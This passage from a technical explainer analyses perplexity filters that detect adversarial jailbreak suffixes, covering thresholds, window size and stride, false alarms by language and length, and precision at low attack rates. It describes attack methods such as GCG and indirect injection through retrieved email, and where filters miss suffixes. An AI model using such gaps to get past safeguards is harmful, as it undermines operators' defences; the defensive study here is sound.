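$$\mathrm{PPL}_2(w_1,\dots,w_8)=\left(\prod_{i=2}^{8}\frac{1}{p(w_i\mid w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

A prompt passes only if every window in it has a bigram perplexity below 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold so that 99.9% of text left out of the bigram counts would pass, and they call it very conservative. A model that gave all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000 on any text. The threshold is lenient enough that a window is flagged only if the bigram model predicts it worse than this uniform model would.

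Scoring with this model means looking up numbers in a table, so it needs no graphics processor. An operator can also see which pairs gave a window its high score and how often each occurred in the collection. GPT-2 computes a token's probability from 124 million parameters, which nobody can read in the same way.

The drawback of a bigram model is that it ignores everything except the previous token. It can detect two adjacent tokens that rarely appear together, but not an incoherent sentence in which every neighbouring pair is common. Unlike GPT-2, it also gives the tenth exclamation mark in a run the same probability as the second.

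*Module perplexity*, a documentation page for an open-source program, describes a filter that uses even less information. It works on classes of characters instead of tokens, counts which class follows which, and scores only a stretch at the end of the prompt. Such a filter could detect an unusual mixture of symbols and letters, but it would be of little use for detecting a suffix made of real words in a senseless order.

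### Why thresholds do not transfer

The best whole-prompt threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found for GPT-2 was a perplexity of about 1,000. Boreiko and colleagues use 38,276 for their bigram windows. *Prefix Probing* (2025) reimplements Alon and Kamfonas's filter with a fixed threshold of 50. As mean log-likelihoods, these thresholds are −6.9, −10.6 and −3.9.

Thresholds of 50 and 38,276 aren't interchangeable. With GPT-2 as the scoring model, a threshold of 50 would flag "This film is good", which has a perplexity of 137. A threshold of 38,276 would miss a GCG prompt with a perplexity of 1,730, the LessWrong simulation's value for an attack of average length.

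Part of the difference comes from how well the scoring model predicts. A model with more parameters, more training text or more context usually gives ordinary writing higher probabilities, so the perplexity of harmless prompts falls. The perplexity of a suffix may fall too, but not necessarily by the same amount, so an operator can't correct an old threshold by multiplying it by a constant.

The tokenizer also affects perplexity. Suppose two models give a stretch of text the same total surprisal of 60. If the first model's tokenizer splits the text into 10 tokens, the mean surprisal is 6 and the perplexity is 403. If the second's splits it into 15 tokens, the mean is 4 and the perplexity is 55. A perplexity threshold of 100 would flag the text only under the first model.

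Windows add a further complication because ten tokens don't cover a fixed amount of text. In this example, ten of the second model's tokens cover only two thirds of the stretch, so replacing the tokenizer changes both the average and the text that the filter averages over. The amount of text also varies within a single prompt. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging frequent pairs of characters or fragments. *Broken-Token* (2025) explains that a string gets its own token only if it appears often enough in the tokenizer's training text. Encoded text therefore breaks into more and shorter tokens than the same text in plain English. Ten tokens might cover most of a short English sentence, but only a few words' worth of characters in encoded text.

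The method of setting the threshold does carry over to a new model. An operator can score the same collection of harmless text with the new model and set a new threshold from the scores. The rule that Jain and colleagues used, which sets the threshold at the highest score of any AdvBench window, works this way when each model scores the requests itself.

### Scoring a window in context or alone

"The perplexity of a window" can mean two things. In the first method, the scoring model reads the whole prompt, and the filter averages the log-likelihoods of the ten tokens in the window. In the second, the filter cuts out the ten tokens and gives them to the model as if they were a complete text. Jain and colleagues' formula and the one in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* both condition each token's probability on everything before it, so both use the first method.

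The two Wikipedia perplexities that Hugging Face measured for GPT-2 show the effect of context on long text. With separate pieces of 1,024 tokens, the most the model can process at once, the perplexity was 19.44. With pieces that overlapped by half, so that almost every token had at least 512 others before it, the perplexity was 16.44. (Hugging Face calls the overlapping method a sliding window, but that window determines what the model reads, not which tokens the filter averages.)

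The difference of three points is small because most tokens in a 1,024-token piece have plenty of context either way. In a ten-token window scored alone, no token has more than nine before it. Ordinary windows scored alone would probably have perplexities in the hundreds, like the very short texts that Wang and colleagues scored, and this range would overlap with that of the less extreme GCG prompts. Suffixes would still tend to score higher, but the gap would be narrower.

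Scoring each window alone also takes more compute. With a stride of 1, the program has to run the model on $n-W+1$ separate short texts instead of making a single pass over the prompt. With the bigram filter, however, a window scored alone loses only the prediction of its first token, because the model uses only the previous token as context.

Jain and colleagues point out that perplexity also rises when text doesn't follow logically from what came before. If somebody asks a question in English and then pastes in a paragraph of French, the first few French tokens are likely to be improbable, even if the paragraph would have normal perplexity after other French text. A windowed filter can therefore flag the point where two harmless texts meet.

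If a prompt contains the same odd string twice, the second copy has low perplexity, which lowers the average for the whole prompt. The minimum window score doesn't change, because the windows in the first copy are as improbable as before.

The first window may be the least likely one even in an ordinary message, because the first tokens have little context. When the protected model does the scoring, the operator's instructions usually come before the user's text and supply some context. The filter should leave those instructions out of its windows, because the attacker didn't write them.

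The same separation is useful when a model reads documents. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will retrieve, such as an email. The perplexity filter in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* scores only the part of the input that an attacker could control, here the retrieved email. The scoring model can still use the user's request as context, but the filter scores no windows from the request, so an odd phrase there can't cause the filter to reject the email.

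## Choosing the window size and stride

A windowed filter needs a window size and a stride as well as a threshold. Boreiko and colleagues use windows of eight tokens, Jain and colleagues use ten, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports the best results with 20. Stride has had less attention, although it can determine whether a filter catches a prompt.

### Short and long windows

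A short window gives a single rare word a lot of weight, while a long one averages the suffix with the ordinary text around it. An invented example shows both effects. Suppose ordinary tokens have a surprisal of 3. A harmless prompt contains one token with a surprisal of 13, perhaps from an unusual surname. An attack prompt contains a 20-token suffix in which every token has a surprisal of 8. With a stride of 1, the highest mean surprisal of any window is:

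| Window size | Harmless prompt with one rare token | Prompt with a 20-token suffix | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 8.0 | −5.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 3.25 | 5.5 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 0.9 |

With one-token windows, the surname scores as more suspicious than the suffix, so any threshold that flags the attack also flags the surname. Lengthening the window up to 20 tokens lowers the surname's score by including the ordinary text around it, but the suffix still fills the window and keeps its score. Beyond 20 tokens, each extra token is ordinary text, and both scores fall towards 3. The gap between the scores is widest at 20 tokens, the length of the suffix.

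An operator can't know the suffix length in advance, but a window that is too short hurts detection less than one that is too long. In this example, a window half the length of the suffix reduces the gap from 4.5 to 4, while a window twice its length reduces it to 2.25. Real suffixes favor short windows slightly more, because their tokens aren't all equally improbable. A short window can land on the least probable stretch and score above the suffix's average.

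Very short windows are still a bad idea because odd tokens in harmless text often come in groups. A misspelled name might break into three unlikely tokens. If each has a surprisal of 13, a five-token window around them averages 9, which is higher than the suffix's average, but a ten-token window averages only 6. The window should therefore be longer than most odd patches in harmless prompts and no longer than the suffix. Some harmless patches, such as a block of code or a pasted table of part numbers, are longer than any likely suffix, so no window size meets both conditions for them.

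### Stride and leftover tokens

The ten-token prompt from the previous section shows what stride does. Its log-likelihoods were −2, −3, −1, −4, −2, −3, −9, −8, −10 and −7, and the last four tokens were the suffix. With four-token windows and a stride of 4 instead of 1, there are only two complete windows:

| Tokens | Log-likelihoods | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | −2, −3, −1, −4 | −2.5 |
| 5–8 | −2, −3, −9, −8 | −5.5 |
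| 9–10 | −10, −7 | no complete window |

At a stride of 4, the minimum window score is −5.5, compared with −8.5 at a stride of 1. A threshold of −6 therefore catches the prompt at a stride of 1 but misses it at 4. The first half of the suffix shares a window with two ordinary tokens, which raise the window's score. The second half includes the least likely token in the prompt, but the filter never scores it because two tokens are too few to fill a window.

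This miss depends on where the windows start. With a stride of 3, they start at tokens 1, 4 and 7, and the last one covers the suffix exactly, so the score returns to −8.5. A stride of 4 would also work if the request were two tokens longer, because the suffix and a window would then both start at token 9. With a long stride, two prompts with the same suffix can get different verdicts just because one request is a couple of tokens longer.

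### The coverage rule

A simple rule gives the suffix length at which alignment stops mattering. Suppose a suffix of $L$ tokens starts at token $p$. A window starting at token $j$ covers tokens $j$ to $j+W-1$, and it lies entirely inside the suffix if

$$p\le j\le p+L-W$$

That leaves $L-W+1$ possible starting positions. Windows start every $s$ tokens, so any run of $s$ consecutive positions must include a start, but a shorter run can fall between two starts. The suffix is therefore certain to fill a whole window, wherever it begins, only if $L-W+1\ge s$, or

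$$L\ge W+s-1$$

At a stride of 1, the suffix only has to be as long as the window. If windows don't overlap, the stride equals the window size $W$, so the suffix needs at least $2W-1$ tokens. The example above needed $4+4-1=7$ suffix tokens but had only four.

| Window size | Suffix length needed at stride 1 | Suffix length needed without overlap | Share of alignments in which 20 tokens fill a non-overlapping window |
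|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 100% |
| 15 | 15 | 29 | 40% |
| 20 | 20 | 39 | 5% |

With non-overlapping windows of ten tokens, a suffix must be at least 19 tokens long to be sure of filling one, wherever it starts. The 20-token suffixes in the first test by Jain and colleagues therefore always filled at least one window. With windows of 15 tokens, the required length rises to 29, and a 20-token suffix fills a window in only six of the 15 possible alignments.

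In the worst alignment for a suffix at the end of a prompt, the filter drops the last 14 tokens. The final complete window then contains six suffix tokens and nine ordinary ones. With the surprisals used above, 8 for suffix tokens and 3 for ordinary ones, the window has a mean surprisal of 5 and a perplexity of 148, compared with 2,981 for a window full of suffix tokens.

A window that lies entirely within the suffix has a score undiluted by the surrounding text, but that score may not trigger the filter. A window that only partly overlaps the suffix can still be improbable enough to trigger it. If windows don't overlap, one may contain the suffix's ten most ordinary tokens while a more suspicious run is split between that window and the next. With a stride of 1, the filter scores every run of ten tokens, including that one.

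### End-aligned windows and the cost of a small stride

Leftover tokens are a particular problem for this filter because they come at the end of the prompt, where an adversarial suffix usually is. One remedy is an end-aligned window, an extra window that ends on the last token. In the ten-token example it covers tokens 7 to 10 and gives −8.5. *C-HAT-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-written Chinese text, adds such a window whenever the regular ones leave the end uncovered. NVIDIA's rule for GCG also scores the end of the prompt, but only if the prompt has more than 20 words.

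If a prompt ends with a suffix at least $W$ tokens long, a window aligned to the end of the prompt contains only suffix tokens, whatever the stride. This window doesn't help detect a string in the middle of a prompt, such as one followed by a closing sentence, so the coverage rule still applies to those strings.

The filter could instead average the leftover tokens as a short window of their own. This also gives −8.5 in the example, but the number of leftover tokens varies from prompt to prompt. When only one remains, it forms a window by itself, so a rare word at the end of a harmless message could trigger the filter.

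A stride of 1 avoids both problems. Its last window always ends on the last token, and it checks every possible alignment. In a 1,000-token prompt, a ten-token window has 991 positions at a stride of 1 and 100 at a stride of 10. The extra windows require about a thousand more additions and subtractions, which is negligible compared with running the scoring model.

Hugging Face recommends a larger stride to save computation when moving the window of text the model reads. This advice doesn't apply to a filter that moves across log-likelihoods the model has already computed.

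Reducing the stride requires a new threshold, just as switching to windows does. A stride of 1 includes every window that a stride of 10 does, plus others, so the minimum score of any prompt, harmless or not, can only fall or stay the same. *LatentBreak* (2025) uses a stride of 1 instead of fixed chunks and sets its threshold from scores computed the same way.

### Window lengths against short suffixes

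Jain and colleagues compared window lengths in a harder test than their first one. This time they also optimized the suffixes for low perplexity, giving that goal a tenth of the weight. They made separate sets of 20-, 10- and 5-token suffixes and measured how often the filter caught them at each window length.

Ten-token windows worked best on average across the three sets of suffixes. They caught 83% of the 20-token suffixes, 68% of the 10-token suffixes and 73% of the 5-token suffixes. Windows that worked well against one suffix length could do much worse against another.

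The coverage rule explains part of this. Without overlap, a 20-token suffix always fills a 10-token window, a 10-token suffix fills one only if both start at the same token, and a 5-token suffix never does. The filter still caught most of the shorter suffixes, so a partly filled window was often enough for detection. The rule doesn't explain why the filter caught more 5-token suffixes than 10-token ones. Each set came from a separate search, so the sets may also differ in how improbable their tokens are.

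This is modest evidence for a window of exactly 10 tokens. The comparison counts attacks caught but not how many ordinary prompts each window length would flag, and flagging ordinary prompts is the main objection to short windows. Averaging the three sets gives equal weight to suffixes of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, which may not be equally common in real attacks. The chart's caption lists windows of 2, 5, 15 and 20 tokens and leaves out 10, although the text reports results for 10. Jain and colleagues report nothing between 5 and 10 or between 10 and 15, so a window of 8 or 12 might have done as well.

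### A comparison on six models

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens with harmless prompts included. They used the benchmark on which whole-prompt perplexity performs at chance, so any success comes from the distribution of improbable tokens within a prompt.

Each of its 1,012 attacks is a harmful request followed by a suffix from one of five automated methods:

| Method | Attacks | How it produces the suffix |
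|---|---|---|
| GCG | 200 | searches over tokens without regard to readability |
| AutoDAN | 200 | picks each token for both compliance and readability |
| AdvPrompter | 312 | trains a second language model to write suffixes |
| BEAST | 100 | extends several candidate suffixes at once and keeps the best |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 200 | repeatedly recombines promising candidates |

Some of the GCG suffixes were also meant to get past LLaMA Guard, a language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe.

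Half of the 1,012 harmless prompts come from TyDiQA, a collection of questions in many languages, and half from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions that language models helped to produce. Alshaalan and Rodrigues sorted the candidate prompts by perplexity into 70 bins on a logarithmic scale. They then drew prompts from the bins to match the proportions found among the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST attacks. The test also includes GCG and AutoDAN-HGA attacks, which they did not use for the matching.

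They did this separately for six chat models, because perplexities differ between models. The models were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Each model scored the prompts itself, using non-overlapping windows.

To avoid choosing a threshold on the prompts used to grade it, they split the data into five parts. They set the threshold for the best F1 on four parts, measured the result on the fifth, and rotated until each part had served as the test. The average AUROC for each window size was:

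| Model | 1 token | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 15 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the window size with the highest F1 for each model: 15 for LLaMA-2-7B, 1 for Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 10 for the other three. At these sizes, AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.91, well above chance.

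The exact best window size means little. Choosing by AUROC changes it from 15 to 1 for LLaMA-2-7B and from 10 to 15 for LLaMA-2-13B. Most performance gaps among sizes 1 to 15 are no larger than the variation between fifths of the data, which was typically around 0.05. The exception is Qwen2.5-7B, where scoring single tokens was clearly better than using any longer window.

Windows of 20 tokens had the lowest AUROC and F1 on every model, with F1 ranging from 0.68 to 0.74. Half of the prompts are attacks, so a filter that flags everything has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1, and an F1 of 0.67. On LLaMA-2-7B, 20-token windows were barely better than that.

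Alshaalan and Rodrigues attribute this weakness to averaging the suffix with harmless text. For LLaMA-2-7B, they recorded where the flagged windows fell. With 20-token windows, 45% of the flagged prompts were harmless, 38% had a flagged window that straddled the start of the suffix, and only 17% had flagged windows entirely inside it. With five-token windows, these shares were 37%, 23% and 40%. Dilution did not increase steadily with window size, though, since ten-token windows straddled the start of the suffix more often than 15-token windows.

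### Why single tokens did so well

The strong results for one-token windows are surprising, since a single rare word in a harmless prompt can cause a false positive. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that Vicuna-7B's uncertainty varies little across harmless prompts, so a single very improbable token is enough to be informative.

The benchmark may also favour short windows, because the sampling matched harmless prompts to attacks by perplexity but not by length. The highest surprisal in a prompt tends to rise with the number of tokens, since a longer prompt has more chances to include an unusual token. If the attacks were longer on average than the harmless prompts, a one-token filter would partly be detecting length. Longer windows benefit less from this because averaging evens out individual tokens.

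The mix of harmless traffic also affects how well the windows work. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues drew new harmless prompts to match three times the attacks' perplexity, the average AUROC of the best windows fell from 0.83 to 0.80. In a separate, smaller dataset built in a similar way, the AUROC of 15-token windows fell much further, from 0.81 to 0.67. In that last case, the threshold with the best F1 flagged 99% of the harmless prompts, so it barely distinguished them from attacks. Five-token windows did slightly better on the harder versions of this dataset, but they got worse in the same way. An operator whose users write a lot of high-perplexity text can't fix the problem by adjusting the window.

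### Separating window size from stride

The windows in the six-model comparison did not overlap, so every increase in window size also increased the stride. A 20-token window averaged over more text than a 10-token window and had half as many starting positions. By the coverage rule, a suffix needs 39 tokens to be sure of filling a 20-token window at that stride, but only 20 tokens at a stride of 1. Poor alignment may therefore explain some of the weakness of 20-token windows, but the results don't show how much.

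This comparison doesn't show that 20 tokens is too long for a filter with a stride of 1. The small differences among sizes from 1 to 15 might also change with overlapping windows, since overlap would help the 15-token windows most. The finding that windows beat whole-prompt perplexity on this benchmark is more reliable, because the windows did better on all six models even though poor alignment put them at a disadvantage. The agreement across models is weaker evidence than six separate experiments would be, because the models come from only a few families and faced attacks from the same five methods.

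No published study appears to have varied the stride of a jailbreak filter while keeping its window size fixed. Yang and colleagues made the closest measurement, using detectors of AI-written text. They cut 973 Chinese news articles, and GPT-5.5 rewrites of them, into 512-token windows and increased the overlap from 0% to 95% in steps of five percentage points. Average AUROC was highest at a stride of 256 tokens for three detectors that need no training on labelled examples, and at 410 for three trained classifiers. Neighbouring strides gave nearly the same results.

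That stability probably doesn't carry over to jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues average the scores of all windows, so moving the windows slightly changes each score a little and the average hardly at all. A jailbreak filter keeps only the lowest score, and in the ten-token example a change of stride moved it from −8.5 to −5.5. Testing this on a benchmark would take little compute, because one pass of a scoring model produces all the log-likelihoods needed to compare every window size at every stride.

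## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

Lowering a perplexity threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts. Operators usually have to set the threshold before seeing the attacks it is meant to catch. Researchers have set it in several ways, each with different assumptions about future prompts.

### Rules for choosing a threshold

Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the maximum score in AdvBench, which requires no sample of attacks and no decision about an acceptable error rate. This assumes that users will rarely write anything less probable than the least probable text in AdvBench. The threshold also depends on a single prompt, so one badly misspelled request in AdvBench could raise it and let more attacks through.

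Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, used a similar rule against attacks that add words to a model's instructions so that it reports less confidence in its answers. For each of nine combinations of three datasets and three ways of asking for a confidence level, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged none of the unaltered prompts. When the added words came from a method that keeps text readable, the filter caught between 0% and 74.5% of the prompts that had lowered the model's confidence, depending on the combination. The false positive rate was 0% in all nine combinations because they measured it on the same prompts they had used to set the thresholds. The filter would probably flag some new unaltered prompts of the same type.

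A fixed false positive rate is a less fragile target. An operator might score 10,000 harmless prompts, sort them from most to least suspicious, and put the threshold just below the hundredth score, which flags 1% of them. The sample has to resemble the filter's real traffic and be large enough for the chosen rate. With only 1,000 prompts, a target of 0.1% would again depend on a single prompt. Ruling out a true rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 harmless prompts with no flags.

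A detector can have a good AUROC and still catch nothing at a fixed false positive rate. OpenAI's documentation for its Guardrails library reports results for a detector that runs on a chat model. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector had a recall of zero with GPT-4.1-mini, despite an AUROC of 0.928, and a recall of 100% with GPT-4.1, where its AUROC was 0.999. A low false positive rate is also uninformative without recall, since a filter that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity filter ran over 3,000 records at five thresholds and flagged none of them, although 346 were successful jailbreaks.

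Boreiko and colleagues set the threshold so that 99.9% of natural windows pass, rather than fixing the share of natural prompts that pass. They call this share the true positive rate because they treat natural text as the positive class, whereas most papers on jailbreak detection treat attacks as positive. They used 10 million windows, so about 10,000 lay beyond the threshold and no single unusual window could move it much. None of the 95 GCG suffixes they tried passed at this threshold.

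Boreiko and colleagues also tested a stricter threshold, using 50 harmful requests and an attack they had adapted to the filter. Against Llama-2-7B, the attack succeeded 90% of the time with no filter and 62% with the threshold that passed 99.9% of natural windows. With the stricter threshold, which passed only 95%, it was hard to push the success rate above 25%. The stricter threshold also flagged fifty times as many windows in natural text, which they concede might not be acceptable in practice.

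An operator who has labelled examples of attacks and harmless prompts can search for the threshold with the best F-score. Alon and Kamfonas used F2 and got a threshold of 997. They note that the right weight on recall depends on how harmful it is to refuse a legitimate question, the expected mix of prompts, and how well the other defences work.

The threshold with the best F-score also depends on the proportion of attacks in the data, so a threshold chosen on one dataset may not be best for another. In the test set, harmless prompts outnumbered attacks by about 73 to 1, and a threshold of 1,000 scored higher than one of 400. By the earlier estimate, the lower threshold caught every machine-generated attack and raised about 270 false alarms. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, it would raise only about four, and its F2 would be close to 100%. A threshold of 1,000 that misses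 a tenth of the attacks could score at most about 92%, so 400 would score higher.

NVIDIA set its threshold using only attack prompts. According to its *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, the threshold of 1,845.65 is the second-lowest perplexity among 50 GCG prompts scored with the large version of GPT-2. This method relies on later attacks being about as improbable as those 50. It doesn't limit false alarms, so the operator has to measure them separately.

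### False alarms on AlpacaEval

Jain and colleagues measured false alarms on AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions that researchers use to compare chat models. The AdvBench maximum set the threshold for each model and each filter. The share of AlpacaEval prompts flagged was:

| Model | Whole-prompt filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
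| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to block one harmless query in ten. They see more promise in a filter that sends flagged prompts for further checks instead of refusing them.

The average false-alarm rates are far higher than the rule would produce if AdvBench represented ordinary prompts. AdvBench has about 500 harmful requests, so if AlpacaEval prompts came from the same distribution, each would have about a 1 in 500 chance (0.2%) of scoring above all of them. The whole-prompt filter flagged about thirty times that share. AdvBench's highest score comes from a set of short English requests, but people also ask chatbots to fix code, translate sentences and sort lists of names.

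The rule's results also varied widely with the scoring model. With the same reference set and test prompts, the windowed filter flagged 2.5% of the prompts using ChatGLM and 16.2% using Guanaco. An operator who copies the rule therefore can't know its false positive rate without measuring it.

On ChatGLM and MPT, the windowed filter flagged slightly fewer prompts than the whole-prompt filter. This is possible because each filter had its own threshold. One odd stretch in a single AdvBench request raises the maximum for windows much more than the maximum for whole prompts.

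### Harmless text that scores as improbable

Some false alarms on code, mathematics, misspellings, irregular symbols and non-English words occur because GPT-2, the scoring model, was trained mainly on English web pages. A model trained on more code and more languages would assign such text lower perplexity.

Some harmless text is improbable under any model. Web addresses, order numbers, passwords and licence keys often contain random characters. If a program picks each character at random from 62 letters and digits, the average surprisal under any model is at least $\ln 62$, or 4.13, per character. If each token covers two characters, the mean surprisal is at least 8.25 per token and the perplexity at least $62^2$, or 3,844. Twenty such characters are therefore enough to push a ten-token window over a threshold of 1,000. The filter can't distinguish this string from a GCG suffix by probability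 alone, because both are improbable.

Code has a related problem because programmers choose their own variable and function names, which are hard to predict the first time they appear. Later uses are easy to predict because the model can copy the earlier one. Averaging over the whole prompt lets the repeated names offset the new ones, but a windowed filter scores only the least predictable stretch, which may be a line that introduces several names at once.

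NVIDIA warns that its perplexity rules are for English only and will produce significantly more false positives on other text, including code, but it doesn't say how many more. Published false alarm rates for code, mathematics or web addresses are hard to find, but Boreiko and colleagues tested their bigram filter on twelve languages. They translated 300 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain sentences, and recorded how many the filter rejected. These requests contain no odd strings, so a perplexity filter should not reject them.

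| Language | Share rejected | Script |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7% | Latin |
| Hungarian | 60.3% | Latin |
| Polish | 52.3% | Latin |
| Czech | 51.7% | Latin |
| French | 37.7% | Latin |
| German | 29.0% | Latin |
| Spanish | 26.3% | Latin |
| Turkish | 17.3% | Latin |
| Russian | 1.0% | Cyrillic |
| Japanese | 0.3% | Japanese |
| Korean | 0.0% | Korean |
| Chinese | 0.0% | Chinese |

The filter rejected one of 300 requests in English. The threshold that passes 99.9% of windows in a mostly English collection rejected more than half of the requests in four other languages.

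The filter's rejection rates divide more cleanly by script than by the complexity of word forms, which is how Boreiko and colleagues group the languages. The filter rejected at least 17% of the requests in every language with a Latin script and at most 1% in each of the other four. The average rejection rate was 41.8% for the languages with complex word forms, compared with 15.5% for the other group.

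How the filter smooths its counts may explain this. Finnish probably splits into tokens that are common in English text but rarely occur in that order, and an unseen pair gets the highest surprisal when its first token is common. When the first token is very rare in the collection, the surprisal is about 10.4, just below the threshold of 10.6. Korean text might therefore pass because the collection contains so little of it. Boreiko and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it would not apply to a neural scoring model such as GPT-2.

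An overall false positive rate can hide differences this large. Suppose 99% of an operator's prompts are in English and 1% are in Finnish, and the filter flags them at the rates measured above. It would flag only about 1% of all prompts but more than two thirds of the Finnish ones. The operator would notice this only by measuring the false positive rate for each language separately.

Other kinds of detectors also have trouble with a single threshold across languages. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) compares the meaning of a prompt with stored English jailbreaks. On one benchmark, the method's AUROC fell from 0.993 in English to between 0.847 and 0.884 after translation. A single threshold kept false positives within strict limits in most, but not all, of the cross-lingual tests.

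### Why long prompts raise more false alarms

Whole-prompt filters tend to flag short harmless prompts. Windowed filters have an additional problem with long ones, because every extra window is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless window exceeds the threshold with probability $q$, and a prompt has $K$ independent windows, the probability that at least one of them triggers the filter is

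$$1-(1-q)^K$$

Setting $q$ at one in 1,000 sounds cautious. With 500 windows, however, the chance of a false alarm is $1-0.999^{500}$, or about 39%.

| Windows | Tokens, at 10 per window without overlap | Chance of a false alarm if $q$ is 1 in 1,000 | $q$ needed for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.5% | about 1 in 500 |
| 50 | 500 | 4.9% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 39% | about 1 in 50,000 |
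| 5,000 | 50,000 | 99% | about 1 in 500,000 |

The AdvBench rule is particularly weak here. Most AdvBench requests are so short that they probably contain only one complete ten-token window, so the whole collection has roughly 500 windows, as many as a single 5,000-token document. If all 1,000 windows came from the same distribution, the highest score would be equally likely to fall in the document or in AdvBench. The document would therefore trigger the filter half the time, even though its text was no stranger than AdvBench's.

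Real windows are not independent, so the chance of a false alarm is lower than in the table. At a stride of 1, neighbouring windows share all but one of their tokens, so one odd word can push several over the threshold together. A prompt with one improbable line of code also usually has more. If improbable windows came in groups of five, a prompt with 500 windows would have about a 10% chance of a false alarm instead of 39%.

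Boreiko and colleagues measured this effect on short prompts by checking their threshold on 27,630 instructions from a cleaned version of the Alpaca dataset, which average 30 tokens. A prompt of that length has 23 overlapping windows of eight tokens, and if these were independent, the filter would flag 2.3% of such prompts. It flagged about 0.1%. Overlap accounts for part of the difference, since 30 tokens have room for fewer than four non-overlapping windows, which would give about 0.4%. The rest may be because Alpaca's instructions are probably tidier than a collection that includes source code and Reddit posts. This check provides little evidence about the false alarm rate on prompts of several thousand tokens.

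An operator can correct for length by making the threshold depend on it. For a target false positive rate of $\alpha$ per prompt, the formula above gives

$$q_K=1-(1-\alpha)^{1/K}$$

and the threshold for a prompt with $K$ windows is the score that a share $q_K$ of harmless windows exceed. This still assumes independence, so it will usually be more lenient than necessary. It also requires a lot of text, because nobody can estimate a one-in-50,000 event from 10,000 windows. A more direct method is to sort harmless prompts into groups by length and choose a threshold for each group from the scores of the prompts' least likely windows, which are the scores that decide whether the filter flags them. Overlap and clustering are then already part of the measurement.

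With either correction, recall falls as prompts get longer, because a suffix must be more improbable to trigger the filter in a long prompt than in a short one. Prompt length therefore still affects detection through the threshold, even though windows remove the dilution that averaging causes.

### How many flags are attacks

The false positive rate is a share of harmless prompts. An operator who has to deal with the flags needs to know what share of them are attacks, and that depends on how common attacks are. If a fraction $\pi$ of prompts are attacks, the filter's recall is $r$ and its false positive rate is $f$, then the share of flags that are attacks, its precision, is

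$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

If a filter has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, then out of 100,000 prompts it catches 90 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless prompts, so only about 8% of its 1,089 flags are attacks.

Better recall would hardly help. If the filter caught all 100 attacks, the share would rise to 9%. For half of the flags to be attacks at 90% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. The same calculation for two published results, again with one attack in 1,000 prompts, gives:

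| Filter | Recall | False positive rate | Attacks caught per 100,000 prompts | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, windowed, average | 100% | 8.9% | 100 | about 8,900 | 1.1% |
| NVIDIA, beginning and end of prompt | 98% | 0.04% | 98 | 40 | 71% |

These rates were measured on different sets of harmless prompts, so the table doesn't show that NVIDIA's filter is better. The filter's result also depends heavily on the traffic. If attacks made up one prompt in 10,000, only about 20% of its flags would be attacks, and a few prompts in code or Finnish could add more false alarms than the whole English sample produced. The calculation also counts only the type of attack the filter was tested on, and including natural-language jailbreaks would lower its recall.

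Alon and Kamfonas cite advice that detectors should combine high recall with few false alarms, because people who receive too many alarms start to ignore them. If only 1.1% of flagged prompts were attacks, a reviewer would read about 90 flagged prompts for every attack.

This is often hard to see in benchmarks because attacks make up a much larger share of them than of real traffic. OpenAI's test used 4,000 conversations, half of them positive examples. With GPT-4.1-mini, 96.8% of the detector's flags were correct at 90% recall. If its error rates stayed the same and only one conversation in 1,000 were a positive example, about 3% of its flags would be correct.

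## Why natural-language jailbreaks pass

Most of the recall figures so far come from attacks that contain a string of improbable tokens. Jailbreaks written in ordinary sentences contain no such string, so a perplexity filter has little to detect in them, whatever its threshold, window size or stride.

### The overlap argument

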